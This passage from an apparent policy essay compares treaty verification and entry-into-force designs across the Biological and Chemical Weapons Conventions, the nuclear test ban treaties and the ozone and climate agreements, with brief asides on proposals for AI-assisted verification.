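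Negotiators had a partial remedy called managed access, which lets a host cover equipment, limit visitors' time in a room or offer other proof that it is complying. It protects secrets reasonably well, but a host that is cheating can use all the same protections.

### The chemical treaty

Governments finished the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) before anyone signed it. The treaty opened for signature in January 1993 with a verification annex much longer than its main text, and took effect in April 1997. A government could not accept the ban while postponing inspections, because one ratification covered both.

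| | BWC as it stands | BWC with the 2001 draft | CWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly reports | Agreed politically, often missing | Compulsory for selected sites | Compulsory for weapons and listed chemicals |
| Routine inspection | None | At most 120 visits a year | Regular inspection of declared sites |
| Inspection on suspicion | Only through the Security Council | If a majority of the council voted for it | Unless three-quarters of the council vote against it |
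| Permanent staff | A handful | About 250 | About 500 |

The CWC's inspectors confirmed that every declared stockpile was destroyed, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent. The United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023. Undeclared weapons have been more of a problem. Syria joined in 2013, declared a stockpile and went on using chemical weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection, which lets any member demand a search of any site in another member's territory at short notice. No government has ever requested one. Governments that suspected violations have preferred consultations or investigations of alleged attacks, perhaps because a search that found nothing would help to clear the suspect. The treaty also did not resolve the conflict between inspection and secrecy. When the United States joined, the Senate insisted that no samples leave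 the country for analysis, and a 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

Mahley thought the CWC was a poor model because chemical weapons ingredients come from a limited number of plants with recognizable equipment, whereas almost any sizeable biology laboratory could be misused. Pearson and colleagues replied that the two treaties overlap, since both cover toxins such as ricin, and that the CWC also leaves out many plants that could make weapons but don't. Mahley was probably right that chemistry is easier to inspect. The chemical industry had also helped design the inspections and broadly supported them.

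Settling the details of the Chemical Weapons Convention before signing it took a long time. It came 21 years after the BWC committed its members to negotiate it, and in the meantime Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population. If the BWC's drafters had insisted on inspections, they would probably have had no treaty to sign in 1972.

### Verification back on the agenda

Members did not formally return to verification until December 2022, when a review conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group's seven topics include compliance and verification, and it must report to the next review conference, in 2027. Like the Ad Hoc Group, it works by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that most delegations support the direction of the talks and that Iran and Russia have raised objections.

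The group did not finish in December 2025 as planned. By the end of August 2026 delegations had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft report. But the chairman had set aside some of the most contentious subjects, including economic sanctions and whether the new bodies would also need consensus. Delegates can also still withdraw their agreement to any passage if they don't accept the whole. In 1947 the Military Staff Committee likewise agreed on most of its articles and deadlocked over the rest. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding" (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026).

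Even if members adopted the draft, it would not bring inspectors. It would set up two permanent bodies, one to review science and one to promote cooperation, but on verification it would create another working group to develop measures, "including possible legally binding measures". Members gave the Ad Hoc Group roughly the same mandate in 1994, and in August the American delegation was questioning the words "legally binding". The protocol looked permanently deferred for the two decades before 2022. Members are now meeting about it again, but there is no draft protocol.

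The working group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Guterres told its opening meeting that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

### Trump's offer of an AI verification system

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The declaration was unexpected, as Fluegel (2025) noted, because the United States had opposed verification since 2001.

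*A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), an article on the disarmament blog The Trench, recounts that the White House published no plan and that American diplomats held a lunchtime event instead of submitting a working paper when members met in Geneva that December. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed three questions for discussion, beginning with "What exactly is AI?"

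Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These are sensible uses, and most would not need a new treaty. DiNanno also said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures" but did not explain how, and ended the speech by calling for new thinking on verification without mentioning AI again.

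An AI system could compare declarations with trade records and scientific papers much faster than the 250 staff planned in 2001. But it would need data that governments have not agreed to supply, and someone would still have to visit the site when the records did not match. *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, in Georgetown Security Studies Review, states that the proposal cannot create a verification regime that members have not agreed to. The only working paper submitted before the working group's August 2026 meeting came from Iran and was about attacks on medical and biological facilities.

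## Nuclear test treaties: sixteen years for a protocol, and a complete treaty not in force

The United States rejected the biological weapons protocol in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats. In the 1980s it had raised a similar objection to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which it had signed in 1974. Agreement on new verification rules ended that dispute, and the treaty took effect in December 1990. Negotiators of the much broader Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 wrote its verification rules before anyone signed, but the treaty is still not in force thirty years later.

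### A limit of 150 kilotons

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they continued testing underground. President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the threshold treaty at their Moscow summit on 3 July 1974. It prohibits underground weapon tests with a yield (explosive power) above 150 kilotons of TNT, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The two leaders had failed to agree on limiting long-range missiles, and van der Vink and Paine (1993) write in *The Politics of Verification* that both wanted something to show that the summit had succeeded.

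The head of the US arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 because the defense secretary would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits, so the choice probably had more to do with sparing American weapons programs than with verification. The limit did not apply until 1976, giving both sides nearly two years to test larger warheads.

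A companion treaty of 1976 set the same limit for peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those for digging canals. Neither government ratified either treaty, though both announced that they would observe the limit in the meantime. President Jimmy Carter withdrew the treaties from the Senate because he wanted to ban all tests. President Ronald Reagan opposed further limits on testing and complained that the United States could not verify compliance with the existing one.

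As a partial remedy, the original protocol required each side to give the other geological data and the yields of two past tests from each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. The United States would not ratify because it could not measure Soviet tests accurately enough, and it could not get the data that would have improved its measurements until it ratified. American skeptics reasonably objected that the treaty gave them no way to check the yields the Soviet Union reported.

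### How one signal could be lawful or unlawful

An underground explosion sends seismic waves through the Earth. Distant stations measure the first waves to arrive, and scientists convert their strength into a magnitude, as they do for earthquakes. They then estimate the yield from a formula of this kind:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constants a and b come from past explosions of known yield, and they depend on the local rock. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) explains that the Earth's upper mantle is unusually hot under the American test site in Nevada and absorbs much of the waves' energy. The rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is older and colder and transmits the waves well. The same bomb therefore registers as larger in Kazakhstan than in Nevada.

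*The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) gives a formula for each site. Suppose a Soviet test registers a magnitude of 6.0.

| | Nevada constants | Semipalatinsk constants |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 6.0 = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield) | 6.0 = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield) |
| log₁₀(yield) | 2.08 ÷ 0.81 = 2.57 | 1.55 ÷ 0.75 = 2.07 |
| Yield | About 370 kilotons | About 117 kilotons |
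| Within the limit? | No, more than twice over it | Yes |

American scientists had known about the problem since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. Subtracting a correction from Soviet magnitudes would solve the problem, but the Americans had no Soviet test of known yield from which to calculate it. In 1977 a US Air Force scientific panel accepted the need for a correction but, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests, recommended one only about half as large as the data supported. With that correction, the lawful 117-kiloton test in the example would still appear to be a little over 200 kilotons.

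The Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. It had some grounds for suspicion, since the largest Soviet explosions in Kazakhstan had become noticeably bigger about two years after the signing. But the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests there from the Arctic. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests might have exceeded 150 kilotons, depending on the method of estimation. The same method put about as many American tests over the limit. The office concluded that the Soviet record was consistent with compliance.

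Even with the right constants, seismic estimates of a test's yield vary at random. Officials described them as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of 150-kiloton tests would measure between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense officials told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore be as large as 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a one in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less, and was just as likely to measure 600 or more. A government that wanted to cheat could not know in advance which way the error would go.

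Scientists could also have reduced the error by combining different kinds of seismic waves. If n independent methods are each uncertain by a factor of K, the combined uncertainty is a factor of K^(1/√n), so three methods with a factor of two give about 1.5. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a few Soviet tests of known yield would reduce the uncertainty to a factor of 1.3.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

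Reagan wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments on the surface record how quickly it shortens. A larger explosion crushes it faster. The administration rated the method accurate to a factor of 1.3, about what seismology could achieve at a site with known rock. But CORRTEX requires foreign technicians at every test and cannot detect a secret one.

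Van der Vink and Paine argue that this was the appeal for some officials, because arguing about CORRTEX would delay a complete ban. Neither was neutral. Van der Vink had directed the congressional study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that had set up seismic stations in Kazakhstan. But their best evidence comes from someone on the other side, Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post. He wrote in 1988 that officials who wanted to slow progress towards a ban saw the method's limitations as "virtues".

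Negotiators met in Geneva in November 1987, helped by weapons scientists from both countries. They decided to compare the methods on real explosions. The two foreign ministers signed an agreement on the Joint Verification Experiment at the Moscow summit in May 1988.

The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. At each site, American and Soviet teams measured the yield with their own equipment, and distant stations recorded the seismic waves. Each government could therefore compare the two methods on a test that the other had carried out.

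CORRTEX put the yield of the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while Soviet seismic stations put it at 140. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that the United States had violated the treaty according to CORRTEX, the method it preferred, but had complied according to seismic monitoring, which it called unreliable. The State Department insisted that the test was lawful. It was probably right, because the CORRTEX reading exceeded the limit by less than the method's margin of error, but American officials had not allowed the Soviet Union the same margin.

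In June 1990 the two governments agreed on new verification protocols to replace the originals. Each side could use both on-site and seismic measurement for any test by the other with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The Senate consented unanimously in September, and both treaties entered into force on 11 December.

*Joint Verification Experiment*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, credits the experiment with making ratification possible. The experiment did help, by showing that the method the Americans had demanded would work on Soviet soil, but a good deal had changed before its first test. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and stopped Soviet testing for 19 months. In 1986 the Soviet Union let American scientists put seismic stations around its test site. The US-Soviet missile treaty of December 1987 stationed inspectors outside missile factories, which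 made it much easier for the Soviet Union to accept them at a test site.

Bigger negotiations also gave both governments a reason to settle this one. According to a Soviet official Paine interviewed, Soviet negotiators accepted CORRTEX partly "not to offend" Washington while they sought cuts in strategic and conventional weapons. By February 1990, before the protocols were ready, the Bush administration had stopped describing violations as "likely" and wrote only that past evidence suggested some had occurred.

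The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force, so the Americans never measured a Soviet test under the protocol. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought the experiment's main result was the chance for the two countries' physicists to get to know one another. (Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, also look to past cooperation for lessons on checks that the United States and China could both trust.)

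### A ban with the details already settled

In the 1974 treaty the two governments had also promised to keep negotiating towards an end to all underground tests. Full negotiations on a worldwide ban began only in 1994, at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The Conference decides by consensus, so India was able to block the text in August 1996. Supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by majority vote on 10 September. The treaty opened for signature two weeks later, and 71 states signed on the first day.

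Article I of the CTBT, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Because the ban has no yield threshold, nobody has to argue about whether a test measured 140 kilotons or 160, and monitors need only establish that an explosion took place and that it was nuclear.

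The negotiators left little of the verification system for later. A protocol to the treaty lists 321 monitoring stations by location: 170 seismic stations, 11 that listen for sound in the oceans, 60 that detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles. It also covers on-site inspections, which any party may request but which need 30 votes in a 51-member council. Enforcement is weaker. *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Peace and Health Blog, 2026) notes that the last resort is to bring a case to the attention of the United Nations. In practice that means the Security Council, where permanent members can veto action.

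### Forty-four named states

Most treaties enter into force after a set number of ratifications. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65, from any states, and got them in under four years. Other treaties require ratification by particular states. The NPT needed the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others, which took less than two years. Naming those three did not delay the treaty, because they had sponsored it and wanted it in force.

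The CTBT takes effect 180 days after the last of the 44 states listed in its Annex 2 ratifies it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, these are the members of the Conference on Disarmament that had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to start or resume it, so they insisted on a rule that covered all three. India objected to being on the list and announced that it would not sign.

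Thirty-five of the 44 have ratified. Nine have not, or no longer count:

| State | Position on the CTBT | Last announced nuclear test |
|---|---|---|
| China | Signed, not ratified | 1996 |
| Egypt | Signed, not ratified | None |
| India | Not signed | 1998 |
| Iran | Signed, not ratified | None |
| Israel | Signed, not ratified | None |
| North Korea | Not signed | 2017 |
| Pakistan | Not signed | 1998 |
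| Russia | Ratified in 2000, withdrew ratification in 2023 | 1990 (Soviet Union) |
| United States | Signed, not ratified | 1992 |

In October 1999 the US Senate voted 48 in favor of the treaty and 51 against, well short of the two-thirds needed to approve it. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect very small tests, and that the United States could keep its warheads reliable without testing them. When Russia withdrew its ratification, it cited the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group. So even a state whose ratification the treaty requires can ratify and then withdraw while others have yet to ratify.

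Only ratifications by the states named in the treaty bring it closer to taking effect, and the most recent of those was Indonesia's, in 2012. Tonga, which is not a named state, became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026 (CTBTO, *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region*, 2026).

Governments that have ratified hold a conference every two years on speeding up entry into force, but under Article XIV they can only encourage the others and cannot waive the list of states that must ratify. In its declaration, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the 2025 conference regretted "the absence for many years of any further progress" among the named states.

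Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, the test ban would have entered into force in about 2001. It would not have bound the United States or China, and Russia might have left. Supporters of the 44-state rule could fairly say that such a treaty would have missed several of the countries most likely to test. Under that rule, though, the treaty has bound nobody. The General Assembly's vote got the text past India's veto in Geneva, but the text gave each of the 44 states, including India, a veto over its entry into force.

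### Monitoring without a treaty in force

Signatories often set up a preparatory commission to get a treaty's organization ready to start work. The one for the Chemical Weapons Convention finished in about four years. The CTBT's signatories created theirs on 19 November 1996, and it has been working in Vienna ever since. Its main tasks are to build the verification system and encourage ratifications.

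By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had certified 293 of the 321 monitoring stations and 14 of the 16 laboratories that analyze air samples, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The stations send their data to Vienna, and signatories can use it whether or not they have ratified. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, including the first in 2006, when many stations were still missing.

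Governments that refuse to ratify the treaty have helped build its monitoring system. In 2025 the commission certified a station in China. On 5 October 2026 it certified the last station on the American list, an array in Antarctica (University of Alaska Fairbanks, *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*, 2026). Russia also promised to keep its stations running after it withdrew its ratification. Hosting a station does little to restrict what a government can do, and the data is useful to its own intelligence agencies.

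The commission's legal position is weaker than a full organization's. Only 50 of the 89 host countries have signed agreements with it on matters such as customs and taxes, and 42 are in force. Its signatories froze the budget for 2026 and 2027, although some equipment is past its useful life. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports European concern about the commission's finances.

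The largest gap is on-site inspection. The commission trains inspectors and scheduled a large practice inspection in Namibia for 2026, its first since 2014, but nobody can request a real one until the treaty is in force. Nobody could request one, for example, when the United States accused China earlier in 2026 of carrying out a secret nuclear test in June 2020, a charge China called "entirely unfounded".

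American officials said that China had used decoupling, exploding a device in a large underground cavity to muffle its signal. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that this could make the signal up to 70 times weaker. By the Semipalatinsk formula, a 5-kiloton test would then register a magnitude of about 3.1, in the range of small earthquakes and mining blasts, instead of 5.0. Khalturin and colleagues found that mining blasts interfere with monitoring less than scientists had feared, because companies usually set off many small charges in sequence, which produces a much weaker signal than one large explosion. But the cause of a faint signal can still be disputed.

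If the treaty had been in force for both countries in 2020, the United States could have requested inspectors to look for radioactive gas and signs of drilling within weeks. Instead, it is working on its own detection methods. On 30 September 2026 it set off an underground chemical explosion to get better at recognizing a decoupled nuclear test, according to Singh (2026), in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*.

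## Ozone and climate: the same treaty form with different results

The test ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed only eleven ratifications, from any states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals it covered. It entered into force on 1 January 1989, less than sixteen months after governments signed it. Climate negotiators copied the two-step method of the ozone treaties and also concluded their implementing agreements, but they have had far less success in changing behavior. The chemicals that destroy ozone have almost gone out of use, while carbon dioxide emissions are about two-thirds higher than in 1990.

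### A convention with almost no duties

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that companies once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and to clean circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up and destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light.

Governments adopted the *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* in March 1985. Its parties promise "appropriate measures", but they must restrict an activity only "should it be found" to have, or be likely to have, harmful effects. The more definite duties concern research and information exchange, which are the only subjects of the two annexes. The convention does not limit any chemical.

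Delegates had tried to finish a protocol on CFCs in time for the Vienna conference. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a ban on CFCs in aerosols, most of which they had already banned at home. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity, which its own companies were a long way from reaching. Each side wanted a rule that would require little change at home. Delegates signed the convention without a protocol, but a separate resolution asked the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to convene new talks and aim for a protocol in 1987, a deadline that negotiators met. The convention itself set no deadline and only allows its parties to adopt protocols.

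### The working parts of the Montreal Protocol

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits how much of each group of chemicals a country may produce and how much it may consume, where

consumption = production + imports − exports

Governments weight the quantity of each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, so a tonne of a less destructive chemical counts for less. They report the figures themselves, and the protocol has no inspectors.

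The original Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from mid-1993 and to 50 percent from mid-1998. The last cut would take effect unless a two-thirds majority voted to stop it. A stalled meeting of the parties would therefore have left the cuts in place, whereas the stalled talks on Article 43 of the UN Charter left the Security Council without troops.

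Scientists soon concluded that a 50 percent cut was too little. The parties could go further without a new treaty because the protocol lets them make "adjustments" to the amounts and dates for any chemical it already covers. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting, and the parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, the proposal can be adopted by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after the UN notifies them. Adjustments need no ratification, and a government that cannot accept one can only leave the protocol.

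Originally the two-thirds majority had to represent half of all consumption, which nearly gave the largest users a veto. An amendment reproduced by UNEP replaced that test with the two separate majorities. Governments have adopted the adjustments by consensus, but they know that a lone objector could be outvoted.

In London on 29 June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000. The decision took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the published text of the *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). In Copenhagen in 1992, the parties brought the phase-out date forward to 1996. *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), a United Nations notice to governments, records that a later round, adopted on 7 December 1995, took effect about as quickly, on 5 August 1996. The parties had made seven rounds of adjustments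 by 2018.

Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties have adopted five amendments. The latest, agreed in Kigali in 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs. HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases.

Trade rules made staying out of the Montreal Protocol expensive. Parties had to ban CFC imports from states outside the protocol from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. They also had to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those from outsiders. Outsiders that could show they were obeying the limits were exempt. The protocol also treats a member that has not accepted the controls on a chemical as an outsider for trade in that chemical, which gives members a reason to ratify amendments.

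The Montreal Protocol let developing countries that used few ozone-depleting chemicals delay their cuts by ten years. China and India still did not join, because they expected to need millions of refrigerators and did not want to pay more for them. In London in 1990, the industrial countries agreed to create a Multilateral Fund that would meet "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost to developing countries of obeying the protocol. The amendment that created the fund did not enter into force until August 1992, so the parties ran an interim fund from the start of 1991. China joined the protocol that June and India a year later. Industrial countries have since paid about $5 billion into the fund, in proportions based on their UN dues.

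The negotiators did leave some details for later, including a procedure for handling violations, which the parties were supposed to approve at their first meeting in 1989. The parties missed that date, used an interim procedure from 1990 and settled the permanent one in 1992. By then the limits had been in force for three years, so the delay did little harm.

### Few producers, near substitutes and a hole over Antarctica

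A few dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the American company Du Pont made about a quarter. Most of these companies were in countries that took part in the talks from the beginning. Du Pont and its American competitors had lost the aerosol market in 1978, when the United States banned most CFC sprays, and they feared that Congress would impose further limits on them alone. In September 1986 an American industry group announced that it would support international limits.

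Substitutes were close but not yet on sale. Du Pont had said in 1986 that it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The protocol created that market, and the companies best placed to sell the replacements were the ones that had been selling CFCs. (Advanced AI also has few producers, but its developers have no safer product waiting to take over the same customers.)

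The United States also had an economic reason to cut CFCs. In 2007 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared official estimates and found that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancers. The benefits to the United States would have exceeded its costs even if it had cut CFCs alone.

The Antarctic ozone hole's contribution is less clear. A United Nations handbook (2018) credits discoveries about the ozone layer above Antarctica with spurring governments to act, first in Vienna and then in Montreal. But British scientists published their discovery of the hole in May 1985, two months after governments had adopted the Vienna Convention. Its cause was still uncertain when delegates signed the Montreal Protocol, because the research flights that tied it to CFCs were not yet finished. Richard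 Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that delegates had deliberately left the hole out of their calculations. The hole certainly alarmed the public, though, and proof of its cause largely explains why the parties increased their planned cut from 50 to 100 percent within three years.

### From Rio to Kyoto

Governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change at the Rio Earth Summit in June 1992. The Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks* summarizes its purpose as preventing "dangerous" human interference in the climate system. Industrial countries also agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels, but the wording was loose enough that missing this aim would not violate the treaty.

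At the first conference of the parties, in Berlin in 1995, governments decided that the climate convention's existing commitments were inadequate. Their decision, the Berlin Mandate, opened talks on binding targets, to be completed in 1997, and ruled out new commitments for developing countries. That exclusion made the mandate possible, but it also made the United States very unlikely to join the resulting treaty. In July 1997 the US Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that left developing countries without commitments.

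Negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol on time that December. Thirty-seven industrial countries and the European Community accepted emissions targets averaging about 5 percent below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

Kyoto's rule on entry into force resembled Montreal's. It required 55 ratifications, including industrial countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States had produced 36.1 percent of those emissions and Russia 17.4 percent. Without the United States, the remaining industrial countries accounted for 63.9 percent, and without Russia as well, only 46.5 percent. Russia could therefore block the protocol, and it did not ratify until late 2004, after the European Union had agreed terms for its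 entry to the World Trade Organization. The protocol entered into force in February 2005. Most of the detailed rulebook had been ready since a conference in Marrakesh in 2001, so the delay came from ratification rather than from unfinished rules.

All 36 countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol to the end met their targets, nine of them by buying credits for cuts made elsewhere. But most of the total reduction came from the collapse of industry in Russia and its neighbors after 1990, years before the protocol existed. Canada, which was far over its target, withdrew in 2011 and faced no penalty. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up 1.3 times the shortfall in the next period, but countries had not yet agreed on targets for that period.

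In Doha in 2012, the parties eventually agreed on new targets for 2013 to 2020. These targets needed a formal amendment and 144 ratifications, and the amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period. By comparison, the ozone parties' London adjustment took effect in eight months.

### Copenhagen, Paris and a rulebook nine years late

Governments had set a 2009 deadline for agreeing on what would follow Kyoto's first period. About thirty leaders drafted a short accord in the last hours of the Copenhagen conference, but Venezuela, Bolivia, Sudan and a few others objected, and the conference only "took note" of it. This was the one time climate negotiators badly missed their own deadline for a major agreement. In 2011 they set a new deadline of 2015, which they met in Paris.

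The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels, and preferably to 1.5°C. Every country, rich or poor, is legally required to submit a plan for its emissions every five years, but not to achieve it. On the final afternoon of the negotiations, the American delegation found that the text said rich countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets. That duty might have needed the Senate's consent, so the secretariat changed the word to "should" and read the change out as a correction.

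The Paris Agreement entered into force in under eleven months because it required so little at the start. Its rulebook took far longer. Governments agreed on most of it in Katowice in 2018, on the main rules for trading emission credits in Glasgow in 2021, and on the remaining trading rules in Baku in November 2024, nine years after Paris. Countries still submitted plans in the meantime, since that duty did not depend on the trading rules.

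The plans themselves are a weaker point. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025), most countries submitted their latest plans well after the deadline, some had not submitted any, and together the plans still fell short of the agreement's goals.

### A voting rule that nobody adopted

The ozone convention and the climate convention both required their first conference of the parties to adopt rules of procedure by consensus. The ozone parties did so. In the climate talks, Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters refused to let a majority adopt protocols, and the rules have remained a draft since 1995. The parties apply the whole draft except Rule 42, on voting, so substantive decisions need consensus.

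Changing this would also need consensus. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 20 November 2025* (2025) describes the most recent full attempt, at the conference in Belém, Brazil. The Brazilian hosts proposed no voting rule, only that the draft rules continue automatically and that the subject stay on future agendas without discussion unless somebody asked for it. Governments could not agree even on that. Rule 42 still has a draft text and a place on the agenda every year, but after 31 years it is hard to see how the process could ever produce a decision.

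Consensus has been a little more flexible in practice than in theory, though nobody has tried to override a large bloc. In Cancún in 2010, the Mexican president of the conference declared a decision adopted while Bolivia was still objecting, and explained that consensus did not give one country a veto. Two years later in Doha, the chair overrode Russia's objection in the same way. Russia then put decision-making on the agenda, complaining of inconsistent practice and of the power of presiding officers.

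### What the agreements changed

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it controls. According to the United Nations handbook, the ozone layer is expected to recover by around mid-century. Worldwide carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2025.

Neither result alone shows what the treaties did. Some economists have argued that the Montreal Protocol mostly recorded cuts that rich countries would have made anyway, since several had reduced their CFC use sharply before 1989. That is plausible for the original 50 percent target but fits the later record less well. Developing countries also phased out CFCs, with the fund paying, and the treaty worked when it was violated. In 2018 scientists who monitor the air reported rising emissions of one banned CFC, and others traced much of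 the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal factories, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back.

Climate agreements also deserve some credit. Projected warming by the end of the century fell from 3 to 3.5°C under the policies of 2015 to about 2.8°C under those of 2025. Cheaper solar panels, wind turbines and batteries explain part of the improvement, and government targets helped make them cheaper. The improvement has since begun to reverse. Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026) reports UNEP's finding in October that the world would warm by another 1.2°C even if every country kept its promises. UNEP attributed the 0.1°C increase from a year earlier to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement.

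CFCs also trap heat, and the ozone treaty has probably done more for the climate than Kyoto did. In 2007 a team led by the atmospheric scientist Guus Velders estimated that by 2010 the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals would reduce greenhouse gas emissions by five to six times Kyoto's first-period target.

### The treaty or the problem

| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to change | A few dozen chemical companies and their industrial customers | Almost every household, farm and business |
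| Sunstein's estimate for the United States | $21 billion in costs, $3.6 trillion in benefits | Under Kyoto, $325 billion in costs, $12 billion in benefits |
| Substitutes | Expected within about five years | Expensive until the 2010s, and still expensive for steel and aircraft |
| Decision rule | Two-thirds vote if consensus fails, binding on all for existing chemicals | Consensus |
| Penalty for staying out | Loss of trade in the controlled chemicals and products containing them | None in the treaties |
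| Help for poorer countries | Agreed extra costs, paid by a formula | Sums that rich countries promise and often dispute |

Sunstein's Kyoto figures count only benefits to the United States and come from a model with a fairly low estimate of the damage from warming. A higher estimate would narrow the gap, but Kyoto would still be a far worse bargain than Montreal.

The first three rows describe the problem and the others describe the treaty, but the two groups are not independent. States could accept binding majority votes on CFCs because losing a vote would cost them little. The fund could promise to cover all costs because they came to about $5 billion, roughly a twentieth of what rich countries promised to raise for climate action each year from 2020.

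The trade ban also depended on the nature of the problem. Customs officers can check a cylinder or a refrigerator for CFCs, but almost all traded goods take fossil fuel to make. The ozone parties considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, and concluded in 1993 that this was not feasible. A climate trade ban would apply almost entirely to goods of this kind. The European Union now charges importers for the carbon emitted in making steel, cement and a few other goods, but it does so under its own law, and many developing countries regard the charge as protectionism.

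Climate negotiators therefore could not simply have copied the Montreal Protocol in 1997. Still, the protocol's design contributed to its success, along with the easier problem, and the HFC amendment is the best evidence. HFCs are greenhouse gases, so the Kigali amendment is in effect a climate treaty, but it uses the ozone system's dated cuts, its fund and, from 2033, trade limits against countries outside the agreement. In 2022 the US Senate, which had unanimously opposed Kyoto's terms, approved Kigali by 69 votes to 27. American manufacturers had lobbied for it because they made the replacements and did not want to lose export markets. HFCs are also much easier to give up than coal, so the comparison shows only that the design can work for a climate measure that industry is willing to accept.

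### The withdrawals and the Antalya conference

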